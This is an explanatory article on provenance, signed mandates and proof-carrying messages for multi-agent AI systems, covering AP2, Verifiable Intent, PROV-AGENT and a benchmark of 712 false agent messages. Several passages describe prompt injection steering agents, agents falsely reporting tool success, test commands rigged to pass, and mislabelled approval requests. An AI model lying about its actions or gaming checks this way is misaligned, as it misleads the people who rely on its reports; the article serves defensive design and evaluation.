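A Provenance record that links to the original message could expose a guessed unit. If the converter added "mmol/L" to a result of 25 that had arrived without a unit, a doctor could open the original message and see that the laboratory never sent one. A Provenance record can also point to a single element of a resource, so the converter could record separately where the unit came from. But saving the original message is optional, and without it the doctor learns only that a conversion took place.

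IHE's *Mobile Cross-Enterprise Document Data Element Extraction (mXDE)* (2024) turns this general resource into a stricter profile for extracting data from medical documents. It sets the activity to "Derivation" and requires every record to include the policy it follows. Agents that extract claims from web pages could use a similar profile.

A sender can attach provenance to a FHIR request in the `X-Provenance` header, but servers may ignore the header and may reject a request whose header is too long. A hospital could therefore send a full history that the receiver never stores.

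The program that makes a change also writes the Provenance record for that change, so an error in the program can affect both. The system that receives the request often writes a separate FHIR record, called an AuditEvent. Comparing the two records could reveal a false entry about what the program sent or when, but the receiving system has no independent information about what the program read beforehand.

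### Prompts, model calls and tool results

In the PROV record of the brakes, `summarize` is a single activity. If the logistics agent runs on a language model, a developer who wants to know why the 70% disappeared needs to see what happened during that activity.

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV to cover AI agents. It treats an AI agent as a subtype of PROV's agent, and each tool run or model call as an activity. Prompts, responses and models are entities, and the record of a model includes its name, provider and settings. Each model call is linked to the prompt it `used` and the response it generated, and each tool run is linked by `wasInformedBy` to the model calls it relied on.

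Suppose the logistics agent's summary came from one such call. If the prompt contained the 70% and the response didn't, the model dropped it. If the prompt didn't contain it either, the fault is in the software that built the prompt. The two faults need different fixes, but the message looks the same in both cases.

Souza and colleagues designed the model for scientific work at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. In their example, a metal 3D printer builds a part layer by layer. Sensors measure each layer, a physics model predicts the results of several settings for the next layer, and an agent that uses GPT-4o picks a setting. The agent also sees its earlier decisions, so one bad choice can affect every later layer.

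The provenance record links these steps, so a researcher can trace a faulty decision back through the model's response, the scores and the physics model to the sensor data, and then forward to the layers the decision affected. Developers can capture most of this record by adding one line above each tool's code and sending model calls through a wrapper.

The evaluation was preliminary. The live link between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still under development, so the researchers ran their queries on a workflow that imitated it. They showed that the queries were possible but did not measure how often the records helped anyone find an error.

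A print can have thousands of layers, so someone also has to find the right entry among many. A complete record quickly becomes too long for a language model's context window. In *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance*, Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025) therefore give the model only a summary of the record's structure, with field names, data types and a few sample values. The model writes a database query, and ordinary software runs it on the full record. This way, the prompt doesn't get longer as the record grows.

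The test used 20 questions with known correct queries. GPT-4 scored 0.06 out of 1 with only a description of its job and the data format, and 0.97 with examples, the summary and guidelines on which fields to use. GPT was grading its own answers, and each judge in the study slightly favored its own model. Claude, the other judge, gave GPT 0.91. The low first score suggests that a receiver may get almost nothing from a detailed record if it doesn't know how the record is organized.

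A provenance record is itself a message, and its reader needs context too. In a live test on a chemistry workflow for ethanol, the record listed energies without units. The agent guessed kilocalories per mole for one answer, which was right, and kilojoules per mole for another, which was wrong by a factor of about four. When a scientist asked how many atoms the original molecule had, the agent added up the atoms of every molecule and fragment in the record and answered 81 instead of nine.

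### What ran and what supports the claim

A record of everything the agents did can be complete and correct even if their message is wrong. Here, the record correctly shows that the extraction agent read the page and the logistics agent summarized the forecast. But the page gives a 70% chance of delivery by Friday, which doesn't support the unqualified claim that Supplier B "can deliver" by then.

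The June 2026 survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* distinguishes execution provenance, the record of what ran, from evidence tracing, the record of what supports a claim. For instance, a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting it. The survey describes nine relations, several of which come directly from PROV. Support and Contradict have no counterpart in PROV because they compare the claims in two texts, while PROV describes how things came to exist.

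Three of the nine relations show why a more detailed log can't answer every question:

| Question about the brakes | Relation | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Did the extraction agent read the page? | Use | Software logs it automatically |
| Did the page's content affect the message? | Depend-on | Change the page, run the agents again and compare |
| Does the page support the message? | Support | A person or a model compares the two texts |

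The survey recommends logging each step, not every word, because logging every word wouldn't settle the second or third question. It recommends putting the remaining effort into reruns and careful judgments of support. Reruns may take a lot of compute, since a language model's answers vary and one changed result could be due to chance.

The survey also distinguishes between links that software logged, links that someone inferred later, and links that the agent declared. Declared links are the weakest. If the logistics agent cites the page, the page may not support the claim, and the agent may not have used it. Similarly, PROV-AGENT's example query for the reasoning behind a decision retrieves the reasons the model wrote, which may not be what determined its choice.

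The provenance checks in Cao and Dou's chains did not test whether claims were supported either, so an agent that accurately copied a wrong source would have passed them.

Scholars of hadith, reports about the Prophet Muhammad, assessed a report partly by the reliability of each person who passed it on. *Grading the Narrators* (2026) proposes tracking claims through a chain of AI agents in a similar way. For the brakes, the factory could then distinguish a sales desk that makes poor forecasts from a logistics agent that summarizes them badly, provided it had enough past results to grade each of them.

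### The cost of keeping and sharing records

If every message carries its full history, the number of entries sent grows quickly. In a chain of five agents that each add one entry, the messages contain 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 entries in total, although only five are new. A chain of 100 agents would send 5,050. The agents could instead store each entry once and send a link to it, but the receiver then depends on someone keeping the store online.

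The amount of storage needed depends heavily on design. *The Hidden Footprint* (2026) compared equally accurate agent systems and found that one used 15.7 times as much storage as another. For the same run, storage varied by a factor of 6.7 depending on how the run was saved. Developers can therefore often reduce storage without recording less.

The time needed to create and check provenance records is less of a problem. In *MemLineage* (2026), which attaches a signed history to each item in an agent's memory, writing an item took 214 microseconds and checking one took 82. A call to a language model often takes a second or more.

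The privacy problem is harder to fix, because the most useful parts of a record are often the most sensitive. The purchasing agent's prompt might include the highest price the factory would pay for brakes, which the factory would not want Supplier B to see. The Oak Ridge system keeps full records away from outside language models, but this helps only partly, because its summary includes sample values from those records.

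A record can also identify a source without revealing its contents. When W3C described how it publishes its documents, it referred to archived emails by their identifiers, although only members could read some of the emails. HL7 allows references that the receiver can't open. It recommends a separate Provenance record for each patient when one activity affects several, so that sharing one patient's record doesn't expose the others.

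An identifier alone would stop the purchasing agent from counting the same forecast twice, as long as the agents use the same identifier for the source. But it wouldn't let the purchasing agent check whether that source supports the claim.

### When only the text survives

All of these records can be lost when someone copies an agent's answer into an email. For this case, *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes Implicit Execution Tracing, which hides a signal in the words themselves so that an auditor can later work out which agent wrote which part of a text.

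A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every possible token a score, and tokens with higher scores are more likely to appear. The tracing method works in four steps:

1. Each agent has its own key. The key determines a shuffled order of all the tokens, which changes with the preceding text.
2. The software slightly raises the scores of tokens in some positions of this order and lowers others, and the model then picks a token as usual.
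3. An auditor who holds all the keys calculates how well each stretch of text fits each agent's pattern, averaging over 64 tokens at a time.
4. The auditor looks for places where the best-fitting agent changes and assigns each segment to an agent.

This method needs a fair amount of text. Suppose, as a simplification, that a key favors half of all tokens and raises their share from 50% to 60%. In 400 tokens, the auditor would expect 240 favored tokens instead of 200, a difference that would almost never occur by chance. In ten tokens, the expected count would be six instead of five, a difference that could easily occur by chance. "Supplier B can deliver 400 units by Friday" has only about ten tokens, so the method probably couldn't identify its author reliably.

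Nian and colleagues tested the method on conversations between four, five or six agents, all using Llama 3.1 8B. They arranged the agents in a chain, a star or a tree, with 484 samples for each combination. The method assigned 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens to the correct agent. Language models given only the text assigned at most 32% correctly.

Two existing watermarking methods came closer, reaching 74% to 84% with a separate key for each agent. A statistical method that compared passages with a typical sample of each agent's text reached 73% to 77% without a hidden signal. Much of the information about who wrote what was therefore already in the text.

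The researchers also tested whether the signal helps find the agent responsible for a failed task. With agent names in the transcript, the best of three diagnostic methods identified the right agent in 54% of cases. Without names, the rate fell to 4%, and the hidden signal raised it to 24%.

Light changes to the text reduced accuracy only slightly. Replacing names and email addresses with placeholders barely affected the results, which makes the method attractive to companies that can't share their logs. Translating the text into French and back reduced accuracy by 2.4%, translating it through Chinese by 5.3%, and replacing a tenth of the segments with unmarked text by 5.6%. In these tests the auditor already knew where each agent's text began and ended, so the losses could be larger in practice.

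Nian and colleagues acknowledge that heavier rewriting gradually erases the signal, and they did not test attempts to remove or forge it. Every agent has to cooperate when it writes, and someone has to keep the registry of keys. A company that rents a model usually can't change how the model picks tokens, so the model's provider would have to take part too.

Agents rewrite text when they summarize it. If the logistics agent puts the extraction agent's text into its own words, the new text contains mainly the logistics agent's signal. Like a digital signature, the signal identifies the sender, but unlike a signature, it can survive copying into an email. The factory cannot use it to trace the information back to the sales desk, because the sales desk's web page never contained a signal.

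## Signed mandates that state what a person authorised

The PROV record of the brakes shows that the purchasing agent acted on behalf of the factory, but not what the factory had allowed it to buy. A shop that gets an order from a customer's agent needs to know what the customer authorized before it takes payment. Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an extension to A2A, for this purpose in September 2025. Its main tool is the mandate, a signed statement of what a person authorized an agent to do and within what limits. In March 2026, Mastercard and Google added Verifiable Intent, a related format for such statements.

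### From an instruction to a signed limit

Suppose a customer tells a shopping agent, "Buy me comfortable running shoes, women's size 9, for at most $200, within the hour." The customer then goes into a meeting, so the agent has to complete the purchase alone.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides the authorization in two. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a Payment Mandate covers how it may pay. Both start out "open", which means that they contain only limits, and the agent later adds "closed" versions for one particular purchase. The samples in AP2's *Checkout Mandate* and AP2's *Payment Mandate* would fit this customer:

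| Limit | Value in the samples | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Item | One product, identified by a code for a gold "SuperShoe" sneaker in women's 9 | The shop |
| Seller | One shop, "Demo Merchant" | The shop and the payment side |
| Amount | At most 20000 US cents, or $200 | The payment side |
| Expiry | One hour after creation | The shop and the payment side |

The agent drafts these limits from the conversation, and the specification leaves open how it should do so. The agent must then repeat back what it thinks the customer wants, according to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*. A "trusted surface", which is a screen run by ordinary software without a language model, shows the limits to the customer. The customer confirms them, for example with a fingerprint, and the surface obtains the signed mandates. The rest happens without the customer:

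1. The shop sends the agent a signed cart with the shoe, a price of $199 and a 30-day return policy.
2. The agent signs the closed mandates with its own key, which the open mandates identify. Both closed mandates contain a hash of the cart, so nobody can change the cart afterwards without detection.
3. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet company, checks the amount, the seller and the expiry time. It then releases a payment credential for this purchase.
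4. The shop checks that the hash matches its cart and that the product and seller are on the approved lists. It takes the payment and returns a receipt.

Ordinary code has to do all this checking, even if the shop uses a language model to talk to the agent.

Suppose a page on the shop's site leads the agent to add a pair of laces for 50 cents. The total of $199.50 is still within the spending limit, so the credential provider approves it. But the items in the cart must match the mandate exactly, and the laces are not on the list, so the shop must refuse the order and return a receipt with an error. If the price of the shoes had risen to $215 instead, the credential provider would have been the one to refuse, because the shop doesn't check the spending limit.

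The credential provider sees only a hash of the cart, so it relies on the shop to refuse an extra sale. A dishonest shop could skip that check, although the mandates would later show that it had sold something the customer never approved.

The amounts also have a unit problem like the one with glucose results. AP2 defines the limit in whole cents, but an example on the same page sets a maximum of 100.50, which makes sense only in dollars. AP2 also doesn't state the unit of its budget for repeated purchases. Software that compared a payment of 19900 cents with a budget of "1000.00" would refuse a $199 purchase that was within the budget. Software that read the limit of 20000 as dollars would let the agent spend $20,000.

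### Three layers of signatures

Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026) describes a chain in which each layer identifies the key that may sign the next:

- **The credential provider** signs a record that links the customer's identity and card to a key on the customer's device. This lasts about a year.
- **The customer** uses that key to sign the limits and to name the agent's key. These limits last between 24 hours and 30 days. If the customer is present and approves the final cart instead, the approval lasts about 15 minutes.
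- **The agent** signs the final purchase. This signature lasts about five minutes, and its two parts go to the payment network and the shop.

A shop can follow this chain from the agent back to the customer. The long lifetime of the second layer suits an agent that waits for a price to fall, but it also gives an attacker up to a month to mislead that agent. AP2 recommends the shortest lifetime that still lets the agent finish its task.

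These chains are short. AP2's current version has no rules for passing the mandate on, for example from the shopping agent to a specialist shoe agent that would make the purchase. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) proposes chains of grants in which each grant can only narrow the one before it.

### What a signature settles in a dispute

If the shoes arrive and the customer wants the money back, the mandates, the signed cart and the receipts would help with only some complaints.

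| Complaint | What the signed records show |
|---|---|
| "My limit was $150" | The open Payment Mandate allowed $200 |
| "The shop charged me $219" | The cart and the closed Payment Mandate both give $199 |
| "The shop refuses to accept returns" | The shop signed a 30-day return policy |
| "These shoes aren't comfortable" | The mandate allowed this product |
| "A fake review misled my agent" | The purchase was within every limit |

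Even the first three answers depend on who signed. In AP2's samples, the open mandates are signed with a key labeled `agent-provider-key-1`, which suggests the company behind the shopping agent signed for the customer. AP2 also allows the trusted surface to be part of the shopping agent's app, so one company could draft, display and sign the limits. If the customer said the screen had shown $150, the signature alone would not disprove it. A signature from a key on the customer's own device, as in Verifiable Intent, is better evidence, but the shop still has to trust whoever issued the credential. AP2 relies on that issuer to ensure the surface obtains consent before it creates a mandate.

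The complaint about comfort fails because AP2 compares only product codes. Verifiable Intent treats even a product's name, brand, color and size as information for the reader, and enforces only the amount, the payee and the merchant. Developers can add constraints to AP2, but each one needs an algorithm that decides whether a purchase meets it, and no such algorithm exists for comfort.

The agent could have replaced "comfortable" with a list of 40 suitable shoes, but the customer would have had to read 40 product names before signing. If the list had contained only one shoe, the customer could have looked it up before signing, but the agent would have had little left to choose.

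*RAILS* (2026) describes a similar case involving Verifiable Intent. A customer asks an agent to buy a replacement laptop charger for at most $60. The shop is on the approved list, the price is within the limit and every signature is valid, but the purchase does not fulfill the task, as would happen if the charger had the wrong plug.

Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, argue that a better format would not close this gap. Software can confirm after a purchase that the agent stayed within budget, but it can't observe what the customer had in mind. Later feedback is a poor substitute, because a customer may keep shoes they never wanted. Bhatia and Neuman consider Verifiable Intent sound engineering with a misleading name, and propose reporting a pass or fail for the rules and, separately, an openly uncertain estimate of the intent. But they concede that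 nobody can calibrate such an estimate properly, and warn that another company's agent might treat it as fact.

The objection to the name seems right. Signed proof of intent addresses the risk of an agent misreading a request only after the customer signs, although AP2's documentation claims that it addresses this risk directly. If the agent misunderstands the request while drafting the mandate, the signed mandate will contain the mistake unless the customer notices it on the screen.

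AP2 does not try to prevent prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads causes it to follow someone else's instructions. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) reports that AP2's security document calls prevention "infeasible" and relies on the limits to contain the damage. For the customer in this example, the worst case is an unwanted pair of shoes for up to $200. But the paper also reports that AP2's sample code for purchases with the customer present left the limits on payee and amount empty. The customer approves the final cart in that mode, so their protection depends largely on how carefully they read it.

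Neither scheme determines who bears the loss. AP2 does not specify how to decide disputes or how long anyone must keep the records, and Verifiable Intent does not cover dispute resolution at all. Card networks and courts would still have to decide whether a customer must pay for an agent's bad choice.

### A signed envelope for any message

Most messages between agents are not purchases. *End-to-End Encryption and Purpose-Bound Governance for Agent-to-Agent Messaging* (Chapman, 2026) proposes a signed envelope that could hold any content sent over A2A. The envelope includes the signer's identity, the time, a purpose and, optionally, an expiry time. The purpose is a short label such as `comms:message` or `coordination:proposal`. Agents can encrypt the envelope so the companies relaying it can't read it.

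Before acting on the content, the receiver must make six checks in this order:

1. The envelope has the required form.
2. The signature is valid.
3. In an encrypted session, the signer is also the agent that sent the message.
4. The envelope has not expired.
5. The receiver has not already accepted it.
6. The purpose is on the receiver's own list for the task at hand.

FIPA's performatives also stated what a message was for, but Chapman's sixth check requires the receiver to enforce that stated purpose. For example, if the factory's ordering system accepts only messages with the purpose `order:place`, it will reject the logistics agent's report about the brakes, which has the purpose `comms:message`.

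Stating a purpose does not give an agent the authority to act on it, however. A misled agent could label its message `order:place` without any right to order brakes, and the envelope has no standard field for a spending limit. Chapman warns that receivers must apply separate controls before they move money. A mandate inside the envelope could state the limits.

The purpose also restricts what the receiver may do with the data, and the receiver must normally delete the data once the envelope expires. Encryption can't enforce either restriction, because a receiver that has decrypted a message can still keep the data or use it for something else. The signed envelope only makes it easier to show which restriction the receiver broke.

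Chapman found a fault in the expiry rule by writing tests from the specification instead of from the existing code. A sender could give a message both a five-minute lifetime and an expiry date years away, and the software applied only the later limit. In the current draft, the earlier limit applies.

An AP2 receipt for a refusal includes an error code, so the shopping agent can remove the laces and try again. Chapman instead advises receivers to reveal as little as possible about why they refused, because an attacker could use the answers to learn which purposes they accept. Withholding the reason also makes honest mistakes harder to fix.

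Chapman's proposal is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. It is not an IETF standard, and the document says to cite it only as "work in progress". The third revision appeared on August 1, 2026 and expires on February 2, 2027.

### Use by late 2026

More than 60 companies supported AP2's launch, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. Google has since donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, whose working groups are continuing to standardize it. AP2 is also an optional part of the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which agents and shops can use for checkout. Once both sides agree to use AP2, UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension* (2026) requires a signed cart from the shop and signed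 mandates from the agent's platform.

Mastercard has published a draft of Verifiable Intent (version 0.1) with working code. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, March 2026) said that Mastercard would build it into its Agent Pay service in the coming months.

A list of supporters is weak evidence of how many people buy anything this way. Mandates work only where a shop has adopted them, as *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) pointed out in October. In September, Ant International, Visa and Mastercard were still working to make their agent payment protocols compatible (McConvey, 2026, *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*). Late in October, PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026) described merchants and payment processors as preparing for purchases by agents. Chapman's scheme is much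 smaller, with one open-source implementation, described in the draft as running in "a small public network".

### Privacy, effort and control

A mandate could expose a customer's shopping habits to every company that checks it. Both payment schemes address this with selective disclosure. The signed mandate contains hashes of its details, each computed with a random value to make the details harder to guess. The agent reveals only the details that a receiver needs, and the receiver checks them against the hashes. If a customer approves five shops, the chosen shop doesn't have to learn about the other four. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) explains that under Verifiable Intent, the payment network can check the payment limits and the shop can check the cart without either seeing the other's full data. Selective disclosure hides nothing from the company that runs the shopping agent, which may see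 the whole conversation and every purchase.

Mandates also take effort from the customer. According to the FIDO Alliance, the customer must complete a biometric step before an agent can buy anything under Verifiable Intent. One approval can cover a later purchase, but a shop that is unsure what the customer wants can still ask them to confirm. Bhatia and Neuman warn that people who see too many such requests start approving them without reading. They recommend asking more often when an action is hard to reverse. Buying shoes with a 30-day return policy might then need less confirmation than buying a non-refundable concert ticket.

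Refusals can also cause losses. In Bhatia and Neuman's main example, an agent pays a deposit on an apartment, and the letting agency's agent then demands the customer's full bank history. A security check correctly stops the process, but the customer loses the deposit. A person could have negotiated or decided to hand over the records. Bhatia and Neuman want the authorization to include a way to undo earlier steps, such as a refund, although they worry that easy refunds would make developers careless about the first check.

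The last objection is that payment companies could gain control over which agents people use. Mastercard wants shopping agents to pay with tokenized cards, which replace the card number with a substitute, and this would keep those purchases on card networks. Mastercard replies that customers keep their chosen card and its rewards, and that Verifiable Intent is open source and can work with other networks. AP2 also supports other ways to pay, and its samples include one that doesn't use cards.

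Open code does not fully answer this objection, because someone still has to decide whose signatures to accept. AP2 lets shops rely on a list of trusted agent providers and work only with certain agents. Shops could refuse every order from a small developer's agent because the developer's key is not on the list, even if the developer follows the specification fully.

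## Messages that carry evidence for their claims

AP2 and Verifiable Intent let a shop check what a customer authorized, but not whether an agent really did what it says it did. In October 2026, Ghosh proposed Proof-Carrying Messages (PCM), in which a claim about a past event travels with a record of that event, and someone other than the agent wrote the record. In the main example, one agent asks another to refund $120 on order 81 and makes three claims:

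- Alice approved refunds of up to $200 for this order.
- The refund tests passed.
- The agent fetched the order from `api.example.com`.

Suppose the first agent handles customer service and the second makes payments. If the payments agent believes these claims, it sends the money.

### What the sender's signature proves

As with the message about the brakes, a valid signature on the request proves only which agent sent it. The service agent signs whatever it sends, so the signature would be valid even if Alice knew nothing about order 81.

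The claims can be false even if the company set up its agents in good faith. Language models sometimes report that a tool call succeeded when it failed. Prompt injection can also mislead an agent. For example, a customer's email might contain hidden text stating that Alice has approved a refund, and the service agent might repeat it as fact.

In the second case, the payments agent receives an outsider's sentence from a fellow agent with a valid signature, which hides the claim's origin. If the payments agent accepts the claim and tells an accounting agent that Alice approved the refund, the accounting agent has even less reason to suspect an outsider.

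### A log that the agent cannot write

PCM takes the signing keys away from the agents. A separate signing service holds them, ideally on a different machine. The refund request would go through these steps:

1. Before each tool call, the service agent asks the signing service for permission. The signing service can allow the call, refuse it or ask a person.
2. If a call needs approval, the signing service asks Alice and records the answer.
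3. An executor, another program that the agent can't control, runs the tests and reports the result to the signing service.
4. The signing service adds a numbered record of each event to the end of a log. The agent can't add, change or delete records.
5. The service agent writes its request and picks the records that support each claim. The signing service checks that the message names the right sender, then signs all of it, including the records.
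6. The payments agent checks the signature and the records against a key it already trusts. It doesn't need to contact anyone to do this.

The service agent could also run the tests itself and tell the signing service that they passed. The signing service would log the result but mark it as the agent's own report. The agent can't change this mark, because the signing service sets it based on which program sent the result. The record proves only that the agent said the tests passed, which the payments agent could already see from the message.

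The executor's record, by contrast, is an attested record, meaning that a party other than the agent wrote it. Alice's answer and a report from software that monitors the company's network connections are also attested records. PCM treats a claim as proven only if it rests on attested records.

### Finding one record among a million

The payments agent has to confirm that each record is in the log, but it can't download the whole log for every refund. PCM therefore uses a Merkle tree, a structure that lets the agent check a short proof instead.

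Suppose the log has eight records, numbered 0 to 7. The signing service computes a hash of each one. It then combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single hash is left, called the root. Finally it signs the root together with the number of records. To prove that record 5 is in the log, the service agent sends the record and three hashes, and the payments agent does the following:

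1. It hashes record 5 and combines the result with the hash of record 4.
2. It combines that result with the hash that covers records 6 and 7.
3. It combines that result with the hash that covers records 0 to 3, and compares the outcome with the signed root.

If the service agent had changed $5 to $50 in record 5, the first hash would be different, and so would everything computed from it. The three hashes are an inclusion proof. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of a million records needs 20 hashes (2²⁰ is 1,048,576), or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

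An inclusion proof shows that a record is in the log, but not whether the sender left out others. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) gives the example of a log that returns ten matching records when it holds twenty. All ten pass every check, but the reader can't tell that the other ten exist.

A dishonest log operator could also keep two versions of the log, one for the payments agent and one for an auditor. PCM therefore lets a receiver require signatures from witnesses, which sign a root only if it is consistent with every earlier root they have seen. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026) uses a similar log for messages between companies, and its witness signs with a separate key.

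PCM uses selective disclosure for the records, much as the payment mandates do, so the agent reveals what it asked a tool to do only for the calls that support its claims.

### Proven, unproven and failed

The payments agent's software gives each claim one of three results:

| Claim | Proven | Unproven | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice approved the refund | The records link Alice's answer to this request | The message includes no evidence | Alice approved a different request |
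| The tests passed | The executor ran this exact command and it succeeded | Only the agent reported success | The executor recorded a failure |
| The agent reached `api.example.com` | The executor or network monitor recorded a connection | The records show only an attempt to connect | No record in the evidence mentions this address |

If any claim fails, the software rejects the message. If none fails but at least one is unproven, the result is `accept-unproven`, which means the payments agent should treat the unproven claims as the sender's word. The company can also require proof of certain claims and reject any request without it.

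FIPA's definition of `inform` depended on what the sender believed, which no outsider could check. PCM avoids this problem because all its claims are about recorded events.

Deciding whether a record supports a claim was harder than building the log. The command `pytest || true` runs tests and reports success even if they all fail, and an honest executor would record that success. PCM therefore accepts only simple commands that start with one of 42 known ways to run tests. Even this isn't enough, because `go test -run NONE` runs no tests and still succeeds. The payments agent also needs its own list of accepted test commands.

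Approvals can mislead in a similar way. An agent chooses the names of its own calls, so it could ask to read a file, name the call `refund-81-approved`, and get a person to approve it. The record would then show that someone approved `refund-81-approved`. To prevent this, PCM requires three linked records: the call, the signing service's question about it, and the answer.

For the third claim in the example, PCM can prove that the agent reached `api.example.com`, but not that it fetched order 81 or reported the contents correctly.

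Some programs won't be able to check every kind of evidence. IETF's *Acta Signed Receipts* (2026), a draft format for records of agents' actions, has an optional evidence field. A program that doesn't support this field must ignore it and still check the signature, so a reader who sees a valid signature may assume the program also checked the evidence. A basic PCM program that can't check evidence marks the claims as unproven instead.

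### Permissions that can only narrow

The records show that Alice gave an approval, and a grant specifies what it covers. In Ghosh's example, her approval covers refund requests of up to 20,000 cents for order 81 and is valid for one hour. The request is for 12,000 cents, which is within the limit. Both agents also hold identical copies of a document that defines each field, and the message includes the document's hash. This prevents the confusion between dollars and cents in AP2's examples.

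In the example, the service agent can't pass the grant on. If Alice had allowed it to, the service agent could have given a refunds specialist a grant to refund at most $150 on the same order within the next 30 minutes. A new grant that lowered the limit to $50 but left out the order number would be invalid, because it would permit refunds that Alice never approved.

In mathematical terms, the requests that each grant allows must be a subset of those that the previous one allows:

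requests the specialist may make ⊆ requests the service agent may make ⊆ requests Alice approved

The signing service checks this before it signs a grant, and the payments agent checks the whole chain again. In 11 test messages, Ghosh simulated a faulty signing service that had signed grants it should have refused, and the receiver rejected all 11.

Like AP2's mandates, a grant limits the damage from prompt injection but doesn't prevent it, so a misled service agent could still request a $200 refund on order 81. The current version can't cancel a grant early, so the signing service limits each grant to 24 hours.

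The $200 limit also applies to each request, not to the total. PCM blocks a second copy of the same message, but the service agent could get a new message signed for another $120 within the hour, and the grant would cover that too. To prevent this, the payments agent needs a separate identifier for the refund itself, like the idempotency keys that payment companies use.

### The benchmark of 712 lies

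Ghosh tested PCM on 926 messages, of which 712 were lies. The lies fell into 16 classes, such as invented events, edited records, expired grants and misleading spellings of web addresses. The messages came from real activity in which tools ran test suites, fetched pages from a local server and wrote files. Ghosh labeled each message according to what had actually happened.

The comparison included plain A2A and models of six protocols that companies already use:

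| Method | What the receiver can check | Lies accepted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain A2A | Nothing about the claims | 712 | 100% |
| A2A with a signed Agent Card | Who published the card | 712 | 100% |
| uAgents | The sender's signature and the intended receiver | 702 | 98.6% |
| RFC 9421 | The sender's signature on a web request, and repeats | 682 | 95.8% |
| SCITT | Whether the records are in a trusted log | 550 | 77.2% |
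| Verifiable Intent | Signed limits | 509 | 71.5% |
| AP2 | Signed limits | 504 | 70.8% |
| AP2, SCITT and RFC 9421 combined | All of the above for these three | 365 | 51.3% |
| PCM | Whether attested records support each claim | 10 | 1.4% |

SCITT accepted 550 lies even though it uses the same kind of log as PCM. It can confirm that a record is genuine but has no rule for what the record must contain. A sender could therefore support a claim about order 81 with a genuine record about order 80. This suggests most of PCM's advantage comes from its rules for matching records to claims.

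PCM accepted 10 of the 712 lies, rejected 626, and marked the other 76 `accept-unproven`. That label is risky because a program that paid whenever the result began with "accept" would act on 86 of the lies, or 12%.

The ten lies that PCM fully accepted all relied on events that were later undone. In five of them, the tests had passed but failed after someone changed the code. In the other five, the agent cited the first version of a file that it had since overwritten. These were the only lies of this kind in the benchmark, so PCM caught none of them. If there had been 100 and PCM had accepted them all, its overall rate would have been about 12% instead of 1.4%.

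### How the true messages fared

The other 214 messages were true:

| Type of true message | Total | Accepted | Unproven | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest messages with evidence | 83 | 69 | 12 | 2 |
| The same kind of message with the evidence removed | 60 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Claims backed only by the agent's own report | 36 | 0 | 36 | 0 |
| True claims written in unusual ways | 35 | 5 | 12 | 18 |
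| All | 214 | 74 | 120 | 20 |

The second and third rows show PCM working as intended, because a receiver can't confirm a true claim that has no attested evidence. In the first row, the 12 unproven messages cited a real approval but left out the option that ties it to the current request. The two rejected messages came from agents that had reached a web server and received a "not found" error. The executor recorded the error as a failed call, so PCM treated their true claim that they had reached the server as false.

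PCM also rejected true messages with an amount written as `12000.0` instead of `12000`, or with a file's location given through a shortcut. Of the 118 true messages with evidence in the first and last rows, it rejected 20, or 17%. This figure is high because Ghosh deliberately included odd spellings, but a language model could easily write `12000.0` too. Software that builds the message from fixed fields would avoid this.

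Checking a message takes only about a millisecond. Ordinary software does the checking, so none of the evidence has to go into a language model's prompt. A message with one claim is typically 4.2 to 6.1 kilobytes, 7 to 13 times its size without proof, and a message with three claims, like the refund request, is 11.7 kilobytes. The agent may also have to wait about a second for the signing service to sign a root that covers its latest records.

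### How far to trust the numbers

Ghosh designed the protocol, wrote the reference software and built the benchmark. Before the first run, Ghosh wrote a plan predicting that PCM would accept no lies and prove at least 99% of honest claims with attested evidence. Ghosh reports that PCM missed both targets. The plan has no public timestamp, so nobody else can confirm when Ghosh wrote it.

The figure of 1.4% comes from a second run. In the first, PCM accepted 23 of 687 lies, or 3.3%. Ten of these relied on outdated evidence, and the other 13 exposed two flaws:

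- Six lies used an approval for a different request, such as a $5 approval to support a $50 refund.
- Seven used the network address `0127.0.0.1`. PCM read it as `87.0.0.1`, but the Mac that ran the test connected to `127.0.0.1`, which is the Mac itself. PCM therefore "proved" a connection that never happened.

Ghosh fixed both flaws and ran the test again on mostly the same messages. Finding such flaws is a good use of a benchmark, but the second score doesn't show how PCM would handle tricks nobody has thought of yet. The 3.3% is probably a better guide, although Ghosh also invented those lies. All the tests ran on one Mac, and other systems may behave differently.

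The comparison with other protocols also needs care. Ghosh modeled them from their specifications and didn't run their software. Of the 712 lies, 450 concerned tests, web addresses or files, which AP2 and Verifiable Intent were never meant to check. A fairer comparison uses the 90 lies that Ghosh classed as about authority. PCM accepted none, AP2 21 and Verifiable Intent 26, so PCM's lead was much smaller than in the overall results.

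Two separately written programs gave the same verdict on all 926 messages, which suggests that the specification is clear. But both programs belong to the same project, so their agreement is only weak evidence that the rules are right. No independent evaluation of PCM seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The code and benchmark are open, so other researchers could add their own false messages to the benchmark.

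### Evidence that goes out of date

Suppose the refund tests pass at 9:00, a developer changes the code at 9:20, and the tests fail at 9:25. At 9:30, the service agent asks for the refund and attaches the record from 9:00. PCM accepts the record because it is genuine and the claim is only that the tests passed at some point. The agent doesn't have to mention the later failure, which the inclusion proof can't reveal.

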